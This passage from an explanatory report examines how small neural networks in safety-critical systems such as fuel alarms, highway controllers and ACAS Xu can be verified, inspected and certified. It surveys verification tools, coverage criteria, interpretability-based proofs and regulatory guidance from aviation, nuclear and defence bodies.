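The fuel-tank network A shows how this finds a fault. Suppose the property is that the alarm stays silent when both sensors read the same level $x$. Then $A_1$ is $2x$ and needs no switch, because its total is never negative. $A_2$ has the total $2x-1$, which can be negative or positive, so it needs a switch. With the switch off, $x$ is at most 0.5 and the output is $2x$. With the switch on, $x$ is at least 0.5 and the output is $2-2x$. In both cases the output peaks at 1 when $x=0.5$, so the solver reports a false alarm in a half-full tank. It finds this case without being given it, but only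 after someone has specified that the alarm must stay silent when the sensors agree.

A network with four hidden layers of 60 nodes each has 240 switches with two settings each, giving up to $2^{240}$ combinations. A solver avoids trying them all by fixing a few switches and calculating an upper limit on the output. If that limit is below the best value found so far, the solver can skip every combination with those settings.

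Cheng and colleagues obtained these results in 2017 on a 12-core machine:

| Hidden layers × nodes per layer | Largest mean leftward velocity with a vehicle on the left (m/s) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5.4 |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 549.1 |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28.2 |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 645.9 |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 13,351.2 |
| 4 × 60 | No maximum found | Time ran out |
| 4 × 60 | Proved never to exceed 3 | 11,059.8 |

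The solver could not find the maximum velocity for the largest network, but it proved in about three hours that the velocity never exceeds 3 metres per second. Proving this bound is easier than finding the maximum because the solver can skip any group of settings once the upper limit on velocity for that group falls below 3. Solving time did not always increase with network size, since the 4 × 25 network took far less time than the 4 × 20 one.

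The velocities matter more to an inspector than the times. All the networks learned from the same data, which Cheng and colleagues had checked for risky driving, but not all met the safety property. With a threshold of 1 metre per second, only two of the five networks with a known maximum velocity would pass. Labels for the hidden nodes would probably not have revealed this difference, because two networks can both have a "vehicle on the left" node and weight it differently. Cheng and colleagues also found that visualising what nodes respond to gave only a partial understanding of their networks.

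### What verification tools can settle now

Newer tools are much faster because they avoid using switches for most nodes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, explain the main technique, bound propagation. Over a given range of inputs, some nodes are always on and others always off, and these need no approximation. For a node that can be either, the tool replaces ReLU with two straight lines that enclose it:

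$$\alpha z\;\le\;h\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

The tool can choose any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In network A, if $s$ is the sum of the readings, then $A_2$ has the total $s-1$, which lies between −1 and 1. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the lines give $\tfrac12(s-1)\le A_2\le\tfrac12 s$. The output is $s-2A_2$, so it lies between 0 and 1. The tool finds this exact range without using a switch. In larger networks the limits are usually looser, so the tool splits the problem into cases with a chosen node on or off and recalculates the limits.

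A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer. Fast methods are often sound but incomplete. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* gives an example of a network with 12 hidden nodes in four layers, which decides whether an aircraft should land or go around based on six inputs such as its weight and speed. The property to prove is that the first output exceeds the second for all inputs between −1 and 1. The simplest analysis calculates a range for each node from the ranges of the nodes before it. It finds that the difference between the outputs is between −6,171 and 5,000. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, the analysis can't prove the property and raises an alarm.

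The printed weights show that this is a false alarm. The figure of −6,171 requires two nodes in the last hidden layer to reach their maximum values, 1,054 and 191, on the same input. But a node that raises the first has a weight of −2.51 into the second. Following the inequalities through the layers shows that the second node never exceeds 10, and that the first stays below 700 whenever the second is on. The first output is therefore always positive, and the second is its exact negative, so the property holds. Here a person who reads the weights can finish a proof that a crude tool could not, although Urban goes on to a finer analysis that also tracks each node's formula.

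Tool developers compare their programs in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered, with 25 sets of problems. The next year's contest had 13 tools and 30 sets. The table gives some of the results from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

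| Networks | Size | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 hidden nodes, 5 inputs | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 128 hidden nodes, 30 inputs | 1,080 | 100% |
| Logic puzzles written as networks | One hidden layer, up to 100 inputs | 100 | 100% |
| Image classifiers | 1,750 hidden nodes, 784 or 3,072 inputs | 180 | 84.4% |
| Larger image classifiers, chosen partly for difficulty | Seven-layer convolutional networks | 60 | 63.3% |

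Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, each within a limit of 116 seconds. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a violation in 47. The original verification had taken from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Four tools solved all the logic puzzles, which are similar to those that make verification NP-complete. The theoretical worst case is therefore not a practical barrier at this size.

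It is harder to say how long the 4 × 60 highway network would take today. The image properties concern whether small changes to one picture can alter its classification, while the highway property covers every situation with a vehicle on the left, across 84 inputs. Nothing in the table combines such a wide range with so many inputs and several hidden layers.

Verification tools also make mistakes. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, 86 of them on the small sentence classifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. Vibecheck, which its developers built with the AI system Claude Code over two months, came second and gave none.

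A reported violation comes with an input that anyone can run, but a reported proof is harder to check, so Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to produce proofs that another program can verify. Until then, an engineer could run two independently written tools on the same question.

Rounding is a further problem, because many tools prove results for exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. The organisers had to choose which version of the software to use when checking whether a borderline violation was real. An engineer can mostly avoid this problem by proving a slightly stricter limit than the requirement, such as 0.99 metres per second instead of 1.

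Most of these tools work best on ReLU networks, though α,β-CROWN can also enclose sigmoid and tanh functions between straight lines. *A numerical verification method for multi-class feed-forward neural networks* (Grimm, Tollner and colleagues, 2024) instead treats a network with smooth activation functions as a system of nonlinear equations.

### Why coverage says little about a network

Developers of the most critical airborne software must measure their tests by modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a point where the program chooses between branches, and a condition is one of the true-or-false parts of that decision. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Take this line from a hand-written lane-change controller:

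```c
if (gap < 10.0 && speed > 5.0) return 0.0;
```

Three tests are enough: one where both conditions are true, one where only the gap condition is false, and one where only the speed condition is false. If the programmer had left out the speed condition, the third test would probably expose the mistake. The criterion is useful because a programmer included each condition for a reason, and the tests check those reasons.

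Cheng and colleagues argue that modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is either too easy to satisfy or intractable for neural networks, depending on the activation function. If every node has a smooth activation function, such as the arctangent, the network has no branches, so a single test satisfies the criterion. Each ReLU node adds a branch, so the number of branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of ReLU nodes.

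The second half of this argument overstates the problem, because MC/DC does not require tests to cover every combination of branches, a much stronger criterion that is infeasible. A ReLU node has one condition, whether its total is positive, so the tests only need to switch each node on and off at least once. The 4 × 60 network has 240 hidden nodes, so it would need at most 480 tests if every node can switch. Finding an input that switches a particular node may be difficult, but the number of tests is manageable.

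The weaker criterion is easy to meet, but meeting it proves very little. In the version of fuel-tank network B with the narrow spike, the four original test patterns switch all five nodes both on and off but do not reveal the silent alarm at (1, 0.3). The fault depends on the exact sizes of several activations, and coverage measures only whether each node was on.

Researchers have developed coverage measures for neural networks. DeepXplore, a testing tool introduced by Pei and colleagues in 2017, measured neuron coverage, the share of nodes whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Others proposed finer measures, such as dividing each node's range into sections and counting how many the tests reach. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage made a set of tests better. Tests with higher coverage tended to detect fewer defects and use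 less natural inputs, so they doubted that higher coverage was a sensible goal.

A low coverage score can still be informative. If 300 highway tests never switch on one hidden node, the network's behavior with that node active is untested. An inspector can read the node's incoming weights, work out which inputs would activate it, and add those inputs to the tests. Using coverage to find gaps in the tests is more defensible than using a high score as evidence of safety.

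### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance allows the most direct comparison of these methods, because the correct answers already exist in a table. ACAS X is a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers precomputed tables of the best advice for a huge number of situations. The raw tables need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and a heavily reduced version still needs at least 4 GiB. A current flight management computer has about 512 MB, so researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables.

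The 45 ACAS Xu networks in the verification competition, each with six hidden layers, are an early result of this work. Engineers wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. The tools check four of these on every network and the other six on one network each, which gives the 186 questions. The properties cover only part of what the table specifies, so a network could satisfy all ten and still give different advice from the table in many situations.

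Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024) regard manual inspection as an essential step in certification. In *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, they describe the Advisory Viewer, a tool they built for looking at the networks' advice directly. The user chooses two inputs to vary, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and the tool shows the networks' decision for each combination. When the user changes another input, the picture updates immediately.

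An unexpected patch of "turn left" in an area of "turn right" should be easy to see in such a picture, even if nobody had written a property about it. But the Advisory Viewer displays only outputs, so its evidence is black-box and does not show whether reading hidden nodes would help.

The number of pictures limits this approach. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal advice and one for vertical. The horizontal system has 40 networks with three inputs each, and a full set would take 1,640 pictures, one for each network at each of 41 relative headings. One person could look through those in a few days. The vertical system's networks have four inputs and would need 13,689 pictures of altitude against time.

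To correct the irregularities they detected, Christensen and colleagues added a Safety Net, a small lookup table of the situations in which the networks are wrong. The 2026 study builds and tests this design systematically:

1. Train the networks on every entry in the original table.
2. Run them on every entry again and compare their advice with the table's.
3. Store each entry that they get wrong, with the correct advice.
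4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest entry. If it is in the stored list, use the stored advice. Otherwise, use the network's.

The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every entry. The results were:

| System | Average share of entries the networks get right | Networks | Lookup table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
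| Vertical | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The guarantee is exact but covers only the entries in the table. Between entries, the system gives the advice for the nearest one, while the original systems interpolated between neighbouring ones. An earlier Safety Net by Damour and colleagues (2021) used formal verification to prove agreement over whole boxes of inputs instead of single points, but only for a reduced part of the horizontal problem. Neither approach can detect a mistake in the original table, because the table is the specification.

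The memory saving is also less impressive than the paper's comparison suggests. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* compares its totals with the 4 GiB the real system needs, but its simplified systems have far fewer entries. The horizontal one has 2,151,680. Since the system outputs only one of five pieces of advice, a plain list with one byte per entry would need about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the Safety Net. For the vertical system, the list would need about 35 MiB instead of 223 MiB. A plain list would give identical advice, because the Safety Net also rounds every situation to the nearest entry. It would contain no neural network, and an engineer could trace every byte to an entry in the specification.

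Networks may become worthwhile at full scale. The study estimates that one part of the complete horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion entries, too many for a plain list on current hardware. But the lookup table of errors would grow too, and nobody has yet shown how large it would be.

The design also makes inspection unnecessary for safety. Even a badly trained network is safe in a Safety Net, because the lookup table corrects all its errors. The method requires a complete table of correct answers, which does not exist for highway driving or sonar echoes.

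### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Inspection and proof can also be combined. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of small networks into proofs of their accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can run a transformer on all 16,777,216 possible inputs, which takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy. The average across the 151 was 99.92 percent.

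They then examined the weights and found a simple method. The network pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can use this explanation to check fewer inputs. One version examines only inputs with at most three different numbers, and works out what the results imply for all the others:

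| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker.

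The guarantee weakens because the proof has to assume that every part of the network the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible. These unexplained parts look like small random noise and mostly cancel out in practice. The proof cannot assume that they do, so the worst cases add up from one part of the network to the next. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using the method more widely.

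The method protects against convincing but false explanations, which the experiments on human inspectors showed to be a serious danger. If an inspector mislabels part of a network, the proof either fails or guarantees a lower accuracy. It never certifies a false claim, because the computer checks each step against the weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to score any explanation of how a network works, however the researchers found it. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof that guarantees higher accuracy.

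Wu and colleagues (2024) used the method this way on networks with one hidden layer that had learned an operation from group theory, a branch of algebra. Earlier researchers had published explanations of such networks, but Wu and colleagues had to find further structure in the weights before they could get a useful guarantee. This is a demanding test, and a certification authority could reasonably ask how well an inspector's explanation does on it.

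Two things limit the compact proof's value for safety. Average accuracy is a poor safety measure because a guarantee of 95.31 percent allows almost 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and these could include the most dangerous ones. A network small enough for complete inspection is also often small enough for a tool to verify without an explanation. In that case, the compact proof adds evidence about the explanation but little about the network's safety.

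### Faults outside the written properties

Formal verification checks only the properties that engineers specify. The highway property, for example, limited the mean leftward velocity. Suppose a network predicted a 90 percent chance of staying in lane and a 10 percent chance of moving left at 5 metres per second. The mean would be 0.5 metres per second, so a solver would correctly report that the network satisfies a limit of 1, even though a 10 percent chance of driving into another car is unacceptable.

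New questions about old networks can reveal new violations. The 2026 competition included a new set of 50 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. The set was named for monotonicity, the property that an output only ever moves in one direction as an input increases. Four of the five tools that took part found violations in all 50 cases. Ladner and colleagues do not describe the set, so the violations may not matter for safety, and the questions may have been chosen because violations existed. But the original ten properties evidently left much of the networks' behaviour unexamined, even after years of study.

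The fuel-tank networks show how the three methods differ when the list of properties is incomplete. Suppose the team has written two properties, both for readings between 0 and 1. The alarm must stay silent when the sensors agree, and must sound when they differ by at least 0.6:

| Fault | Four tests, with every node switched on and off | Verification of the two properties | Reading the weights |
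|---|---|---|---|
| Network A sounds a false alarm in a half-full tank | Missed | Found | Found |
| The spike silences network B at (1, 0.3) | Missed | Found | Found, with only five nodes to read |
| Network C stays silent when the first sensor breaks and reads −0.6 | Missed | Missed | Found, if the inspector asks about negative readings |

Verification would find the first two faults more reliably than a person would, and much faster in a larger network. In the third case, the fault lies outside the range the team specified, so verification would correctly prove both properties, and finding the fault would require an inspector to question that range.

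The doctors who questioned the asthma rule and the researchers who noticed the overpriced bathrooms found real faults without a written property to check. However, the models they inspected gave each input its own visible rule or weight. The nearest example from aviation is the irregularities that Christensen and colleagues mention, which were found by looking at outputs. The evidence that reading hidden nodes finds unspecified faults in trained networks is therefore much weaker than the evidence that verification tools find specified ones.

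A suspicion raised by inspection is most useful when the engineer turns it into a new property to verify. For example, after noticing how network C treats negative numbers, the engineer can extend the sensor range to −1 and rerun the verification tool. The tool will return a counterexample such as (−0.6, 0), which anyone can check in seconds. After the team repairs the network, the tool can prove that the wider range contains no counterexamples.

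## How safety engineers and regulators have treated inspection

A team can give an assessor proofs, counterexamples and an account of every hidden node, but the assessor decides what counts as evidence. Safety engineers have written guidance on neural networks since the mid-1990s. Most of it covers training data, tests and the system around the network, and very little of it calls for reading the weights.

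### Early guidance from York and Lloyd's Register

In 1996, Bedford, Morgan and Austin at the University of York listed what a future standard for safety-critical neural networks should contain. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019), a guide from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, sets out 18 of the York requirements, none of which mentions weights or hidden nodes. Developers would have to explain where the network's goals come from, how the training data represent those goals, and how much their managers and engineers know about neural networks.

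Two of the requirements might still lead developers to look inside the network. One is that testers investigate its behaviour over the whole range of inputs, which no list of test patterns can cover. The other is that developers build the network so that they can carry out two standard safety analyses. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers suppose that each component fails in turn and work out the consequences. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each signal and asks what could cause each change and what would follow.

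An FMEA of the fuel-tank alarm could treat each hidden node as a component. If node $B_1$ sticks at zero, network B stays silent however much higher the first sensor reads. Checking for this is the same as the removal test. The analysis helps with hardware faults, such as a memory error that reverses the sign of $B_1$'s outgoing weight and silences the same alarms. But it would miss the false alarm in network A, where both nodes are working as designed. HAZOP is more useful for network C. The guide word "less", applied to the first sensor, prompts the group to ask what happens when the reading falls below zero, and they can find out by running the network, without reading its weights.

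These methods are still the usual starting point. Chambers (2025), in slides for the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed adapting HAZOP, a version of FMEA and two related methods to industrial AI. The slides carry a notice that they do not necessarily reflect HSE policy.

Lloyd's Register, a British company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, commissioned Aston University to write guidelines for its assessors. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, argued that a network only looks like a compact black box and that assessors can validate one. The guidelines, written for software assessors who were not neural network specialists, concentrate on how developers specified the task, prepared the data, and trained and tested the network, more than on inspecting the network itself.

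In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues compare a network to compiled software. The general program that trains and runs networks is like a compiler, training is like compilation, and the weights are like machine code. Assessors can certify the program by ordinary methods because it is fairly short and does not depend on the application. Only the weights are specific to the application, and they are much harder to interpret than source code. Nabney and colleagues therefore conclude that assessment has to be statistical. They think this may even be an advantage, since safety cases typically set a limit on the probability of failure.

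Reviewers can usually skip reviewing machine code because they have read the source code it came from. A network has no readable source, only training data and a training procedure, so the statistics also have to make up for the missing review. The conclusion is also too strong for the smallest networks, since two lines of algebra establish what fuel-tank network B does for every input, without any statistics.

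The Aston and Lloyd's Register team tried the guidelines on two applications. The first, Questar, used recordings of brain activity to detect sleep disorders. It scored wakefulness from −1 to 1 for each second of the night, and analysed a night's recording in 10 seconds, compared with about an hour for a person. The assessors praised the tests, which included 7,200 samples, but noted that the developers had set their performance targets only at the end of the project. Questar also had a known tendency to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and the system did not monitor for such data.

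Reading the weights might have explained that problem. Questar used radial basis function nodes, each of which responds to how close an input is to a stored point. If the function is the common bell-shaped one, an input far from every stored point leaves all the nodes near zero, so the output biases alone decide the answer. An inspector could predict from those biases how the network would classify unfamiliar data.

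The second application was a prototype for setting a car engine's ignition timing and fuel injection, meant to replace simple interpolation between measured values in a lookup table. The assessors found it difficult to trace design features to the specification. They also noticed that nobody had checked the assumption that noise was equally large throughout the data.

None of the reported findings came from reading weights. Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors could verify a well-run neural network project about as effectively as conventional software. Two cases are weak evidence for this, especially since the study recorded how closely the developers followed good practice, not how often the networks later failed. Nabney and colleagues also considered formal proof generally impractical, but it is now practical for many small ReLU networks.

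In the project's second year, Fischer's *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (1997) concentrated on the training data. One problem Fischer lists is data in which the same input has more than one correct output. Suppose half the drivers pass a stopped lorry on the left, moving sideways at 1 metre per second, and half pass it on the right at the same sideways speed. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average, which is no sideways movement, so the car drives into the lorry. An inspector might find sensible nodes for "lorry ahead" and "left lane clear" and still miss this problem, but a plot of the training data would show it immediately.

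In a 2001 survey for the HSE, Lisboa reviewed the industrial use of safety-related networks. Kurd and Kelly cite the survey as an extensive review and add that such networks had remained in advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for them.

### Kurd and Kelly's five goals

Kurd and Kelly set out to supply the structure of such an argument in 2003. They used Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which each safety claim rests on narrower claims and eventually on evidence. Their top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe for a specified function in its safety-critical setting. Four other goals support it, and the fuel-tank networks show what each one demands:

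| Goal | What the team must show | Fuel-tank example |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | The network has learned the right function, or a safe part of it | B computes the difference between the sensors, and A does not |
| G3 | Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable | All three networks pass, because their weights no longer change |
| G4 | It tolerates faulty inputs | When the first sensor breaks and reads −0.6, B sounds the alarm and C stays silent |
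| G5 | It does not produce hazardous outputs | The spike silences B at (1, 0.3), where the sensors disagree badly |

G3 matters mainly for networks that keep learning in service, because they might forget something they once got right. For G5, Kurd and Kelly suggest monitoring the output or limiting its range. That would work for a steering angle but not for this alarm, because zero is a normal output that is dangerous only when the sensors disagree.

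The case for inspection depends on G2. The British defence standard of the time, 00-55, called for safety arguments based on analysis as well as tests. Kurd and Kelly reject methods that examine only outputs for G2 because engineers who rely on them cannot explain the network's outputs or say how the network will generalise, so they have no good way to identify the hazards it might cause.

They are right that a list of outputs cannot establish which function a network computes, as networks A and B showed. But they consider only output-only methods and the study of each neuron or weight, which leaves out formal verification. If a solver proves that a network's output stays within 0.01 of $|x_1-x_2|$ for all readings from 0 to 1, the team has met G2 over that range without labelling anything. They have therefore shown that white-box evidence is needed, but not that a human inspector has to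 provide it.

Verification can meet G2 only when someone can write down the target function. Nobody can do that for sonar echoes, so a solver has nothing to compare the network with. An inspector can still compare the nodes with what sonar operators listen for, although the sonar studies found only a loose resemblance. Inspection is therefore most needed for G2 when inspectors have the weakest standard to compare the network with.

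Kurd and Kelly did not expect inspection to work on ordinary networks, so they recommended designing networks in which each parameter has a meaningful description. A designer could, for example, divide a task among modules or use familiar functions from the field, as van der Zwaag and colleagues did with image filters. Kurd and Kelly warned that such constraints could reduce performance. Their goals are criteria for a future safety case, and they did not apply them to an actual network.

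### Tracing hidden nodes or tracing decisions

In 2017, Cheng and colleagues described certification as three tasks: showing that the specification is valid, that people can understand the implementation, and that the implementation is correct. Their second task includes neuron-to-feature traceability, which links hidden nodes to conditions in the world.

They achieved this only in part, although their highway networks were small. A node in the last of four hidden layers receives values that earlier layers have already combined repeatedly, so its incoming weights no longer correspond to anything on the road.

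A year later, Diehl, who had worked on that paper, joined Aravantinos in taking nearly the opposite view. They wrote that researchers acknowledged that interpreting the role of one particular neuron was impossible, at least for the time being. They considered automatically linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, but rejected the idea because a reviewer who followed the link would understand neither end. They proposed tracing the data and the engineers' decisions instead, because people can understand those.

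Their scheme replaces the missing low-level requirements with everything the training software needs to produce the weights, including the training data, the network's layout and the learning configuration (settings such as the random seed and the software versions). For a small network, an assessor can test this trace directly by retraining the network from the stored files, which may take minutes, and checking that the weights come out the same.

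Aravantinos and Diehl add a domain coverage model to link the data to the requirements. It divides the operating conditions into parts, and engineers trace each training example to one part. If a car has to recognise obstacles in a city, "urban" is too broad to justify including any particular picture, so the model might list one-way streets and roundabouts. A part with too many examples probably needs dividing, and a part with very few may be too narrow, but Aravantinos and Diehl don't set exact limits.

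For the fuel tank, the parts might be an empty tank, a half-full tank, a full tank, one sensor reading too high and one reading too low. When the team traces the four test patterns to this model, none of them matches the half-full tank. Someone would then add (0.5, 0.5) to the tests, and network A would fail before anyone had read its weights.

The last part of the scheme records how the engineers developed the network. Developers mostly try a design, test it and change it, so Aravantinos and Diehl want them to trace each version to the previous one, with a score showing that it is better. This record depends heavily on the tests. Networks A and B both score perfectly on the four original patterns, so the record would give no reason to replace A with B.

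Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by claiming that the final version was the first attempt. They consider requiring everyone to start from a catalogue of simple networks and add, say, one layer at a time, but fear that this would be too restrictive. The record could also reveal a supplier's trade secrets.

SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and the reviews appear with the paper. One reviewer welcomed a method that engineers could apply immediately. Another liked the record of versions but objected that tracing requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. A third found the ideas too rough to judge. The second reviewer's objection is the most serious, because a network can learn the wrong function from well-documented data.

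Both proposals depend on the type of network. Aravantinos and Diehl's claim that nobody can interpret a single neuron was reasonable for the deep image networks they had in mind, but it is false for the two nodes that detect symmetry in the 1986 network of Rumelhart and colleagues, or for a node whose nine weights form an edge filter. Cheng and colleagues assume that a node has one identifiable meaning, but Méloux and colleagues found thousands of valid explanations for a network with 25 weights and biases.

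In a small network, an engineer can avoid much of that ambiguity by recording an exact condition instead of a label. The entry for $A_2$ would be $x_1+x_2>1$, with its outgoing weight of −2 and the version of the weights it applies to, and not "both sensors high". The two kinds of trace then detect different faults:

| Fault | Data trace with a coverage model | Node trace with exact conditions |
|---|---|---|
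| Network A sounds a false alarm in a half-full tank | Found, if the model includes half-full tanks | Found |
| The spike silences network B at (1, 0.3) | Probably missed | Found, because three nodes match no feature of the task |
| Network C ignores a broken sensor that reads −0.6 | Found, if the model includes readings below zero | Found, if the inspector asks about negative readings |

The spike shows why it is useful to trace backwards from nodes to requirements. Its three nodes are like a function in ordinary code that can't be traced to any requirement, and a reviewer should ask what they are for. But the US Federal Aviation Administration's worry about reverse engineering applies to every entry in a node trace. The entry "Active when the readings add up to more than 1" describes what the node does, and somebody still has to decide whether a fuel alarm should contain such a node.

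### Rules from a flight-control network

NASA flight-tested a network that researchers had examined in roughly this way. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004) describe a control system for a modified F-15 fighter that used two types of network. One had fixed weights and estimated how the aircraft would respond to its controls. The other kept learning during flight so that the system could adapt if, for example, part of the control machinery failed.

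The learning network was a dynamic cell structure, which is easier to read than the ReLU networks discussed so far. Each neuron's weights are the coordinates of a point, such as a particular speed, altitude and angle of flight, so the weights have direct physical meanings, as Kurd and Kelly had recommended. For each new flight condition, the network finds the neuron with the closest point. All the conditions closest to one neuron's point form that neuron's cell.

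Darrah and colleagues turned the cells into rules as follows:

1. Train the network and record the closest neuron for each training example.
2. Collect the examples that share a closest neuron.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each input and output among those examples.
4. Write the ranges as an if-then rule.

One of the resulting rules covers speeds between Mach 0.739 and 0.774, altitudes between 20,271 and 21,234, and narrow ranges of two flight angles. It gives a range of 0.346 to 0.409 for one of the aircraft's stability coefficients under those conditions.

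Darrah and colleagues compared such rules with the project's requirements and interface documents. A reviewer could check that the input ranges stayed within the aircraft's permitted speeds and altitudes. The comparison could reveal that a programmer had started the first two neurons at zero, which might extend some cells to flight conditions the aircraft should never encounter. Reviewers could also look for sudden jumps in a coefficient between neighbouring rules, since the designers might want smooth transitions. In the three printed rules, two of the four outputs are always exactly zero, which a flight-control engineer could question at once.

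The rules only approximated the network. On a standard set of 150 iris flowers, they matched the network's classification for 82 percent and disagreed on about 27 flowers. The flight rules also have gaps. An altitude of 20,268 satisfies none of the three printed rules, because the first starts at 20,271 and the second ends at 20,264. The network has no such gap, since some neuron is always closest.

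These errors arise because a rule describes a box around the training examples, while the real cell has slanting sides. A later geometric method produced rules that matched a trained network of this type exactly, but Darrah and colleagues had warned that an exact description of the cells could be as hard to understand as the weights. Towell and Shavlik faced the same choice between exactness and readability when they simplified their promoter network and lost nearly all of its mistakes.

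Extracted rules describe a network only at the moment of extraction, which is a further problem if the network keeps learning in flight. An inspector would have to extract the rules again after each change, and could not approve in advance what the network might learn.

The system completed its flight tests successfully, but Darrah and colleagues do not present the rules as the reason NASA allowed the flights. Their flight rules came from a simulator, and they were still looking for a way to measure how accurate those rules were. The work influenced later guidance. *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007) supplements an IEEE standard for checking software and covers rule extraction alongside hazard analysis, tests and monitoring in operation. Engineers can cite the guide when they propose rule extraction, but it does not oblige a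 regulator to accept the method.

### The nuclear industry's view in 2026

Safety engineers remained pessimistic well after these early projects. Hessami and Sutherland (2019), in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, reported that practitioners considered it impossible to prove neural network systems acceptably safe for autonomous vehicles and automated process control. One of the main problems they named was the difficulty of showing how a network reaches its conclusions.

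The most detailed recent account is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear safety regulator. The report is advice and creates no legal duties. Adelard points out that developers cannot derive detailed requirements for an AI component and trace them into its implementation, so many of the usual design checks are unavailable. The training data become the specification, and they may not match what the designers intended.

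Adelard also explains why networks are difficult to repair. A programmer can usually correct one faulty line and leave the rest of a program alone, but developers correct a network by changing the data or the model, which also affects its behaviour on inputs it previously handled correctly. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict the effect "for all but the simplest models".

A small network can fall within that exception. Suppose an engineer raises $B_1$'s outgoing weight in fuel-tank network B from 1 to 1.1. The output changes only when the first sensor reads higher than the second, and it rises by a tenth of the difference. The alarm then sounds when the first sensor is about 0.45 higher, instead of 0.5.

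Retraining is harder to predict because it can alter every weight at once. For a small network, the team can use a solver to search for the largest difference between the old and new versions' outputs over the permitted range of inputs. If that difference is too small to affect any requirement, the earlier safety evidence about the outputs still applies, but the engineers would have to redo the node trace.

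Adelard also objects that an AI model's output often varies so irregularly between tested inputs that engineers cannot assume anything about the inputs in between. This is correct if they see only outputs. If they have the weights of a small ReLU network, they can check the corners of each linear region instead.

The UK nuclear industry justifies computer-based systems in two parts. Developers must demonstrate good practice throughout production, and other engineers must then independently assess whether the finished system is fit for its purpose. Adelard finds both parts difficult for AI because good practice is still changing and assessors of a complex model can often only run black-box tests of its behaviour. If the network were small, they could also verify it with their own solver, write their own account of its nodes and compare that with the developers' account.

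Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including the people who supervise the AI component and any monitor that can override it, before analysing the component itself. The safety argument may then depend much less on the network. If a simple, conventional circuit shuts down a pump whenever the pressure is too high, a wrong output from the network can stop production but cannot burst the pipe. Inspecting the hidden nodes would matter more for reliability than for safety in that case.

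### Aviation, railways and road vehicles

European aviation has approached the problem by changing the development process. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, worked with the company Daedalean on two reports. The 2020 report introduced a W-shaped process, which adapts the V-shaped diagram of ordinary software development, where each stage of design has a matching stage of verification. Developers first verify that training has worked. They then convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, since the conversion can change its behaviour.

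This process lets assessors check a network at several points without linking any weight to a requirement. According to Aviation Today (2021), the second report also defined the role of explainability for the different people involved in certification. A pilot might want a reason for one piece of advice, while a certification engineer needs to know what the network would do in situations that have not yet occurred. An account of the hidden nodes could help the engineer but would be of little use to the pilot. The reports record joint research and do not bind applicants.

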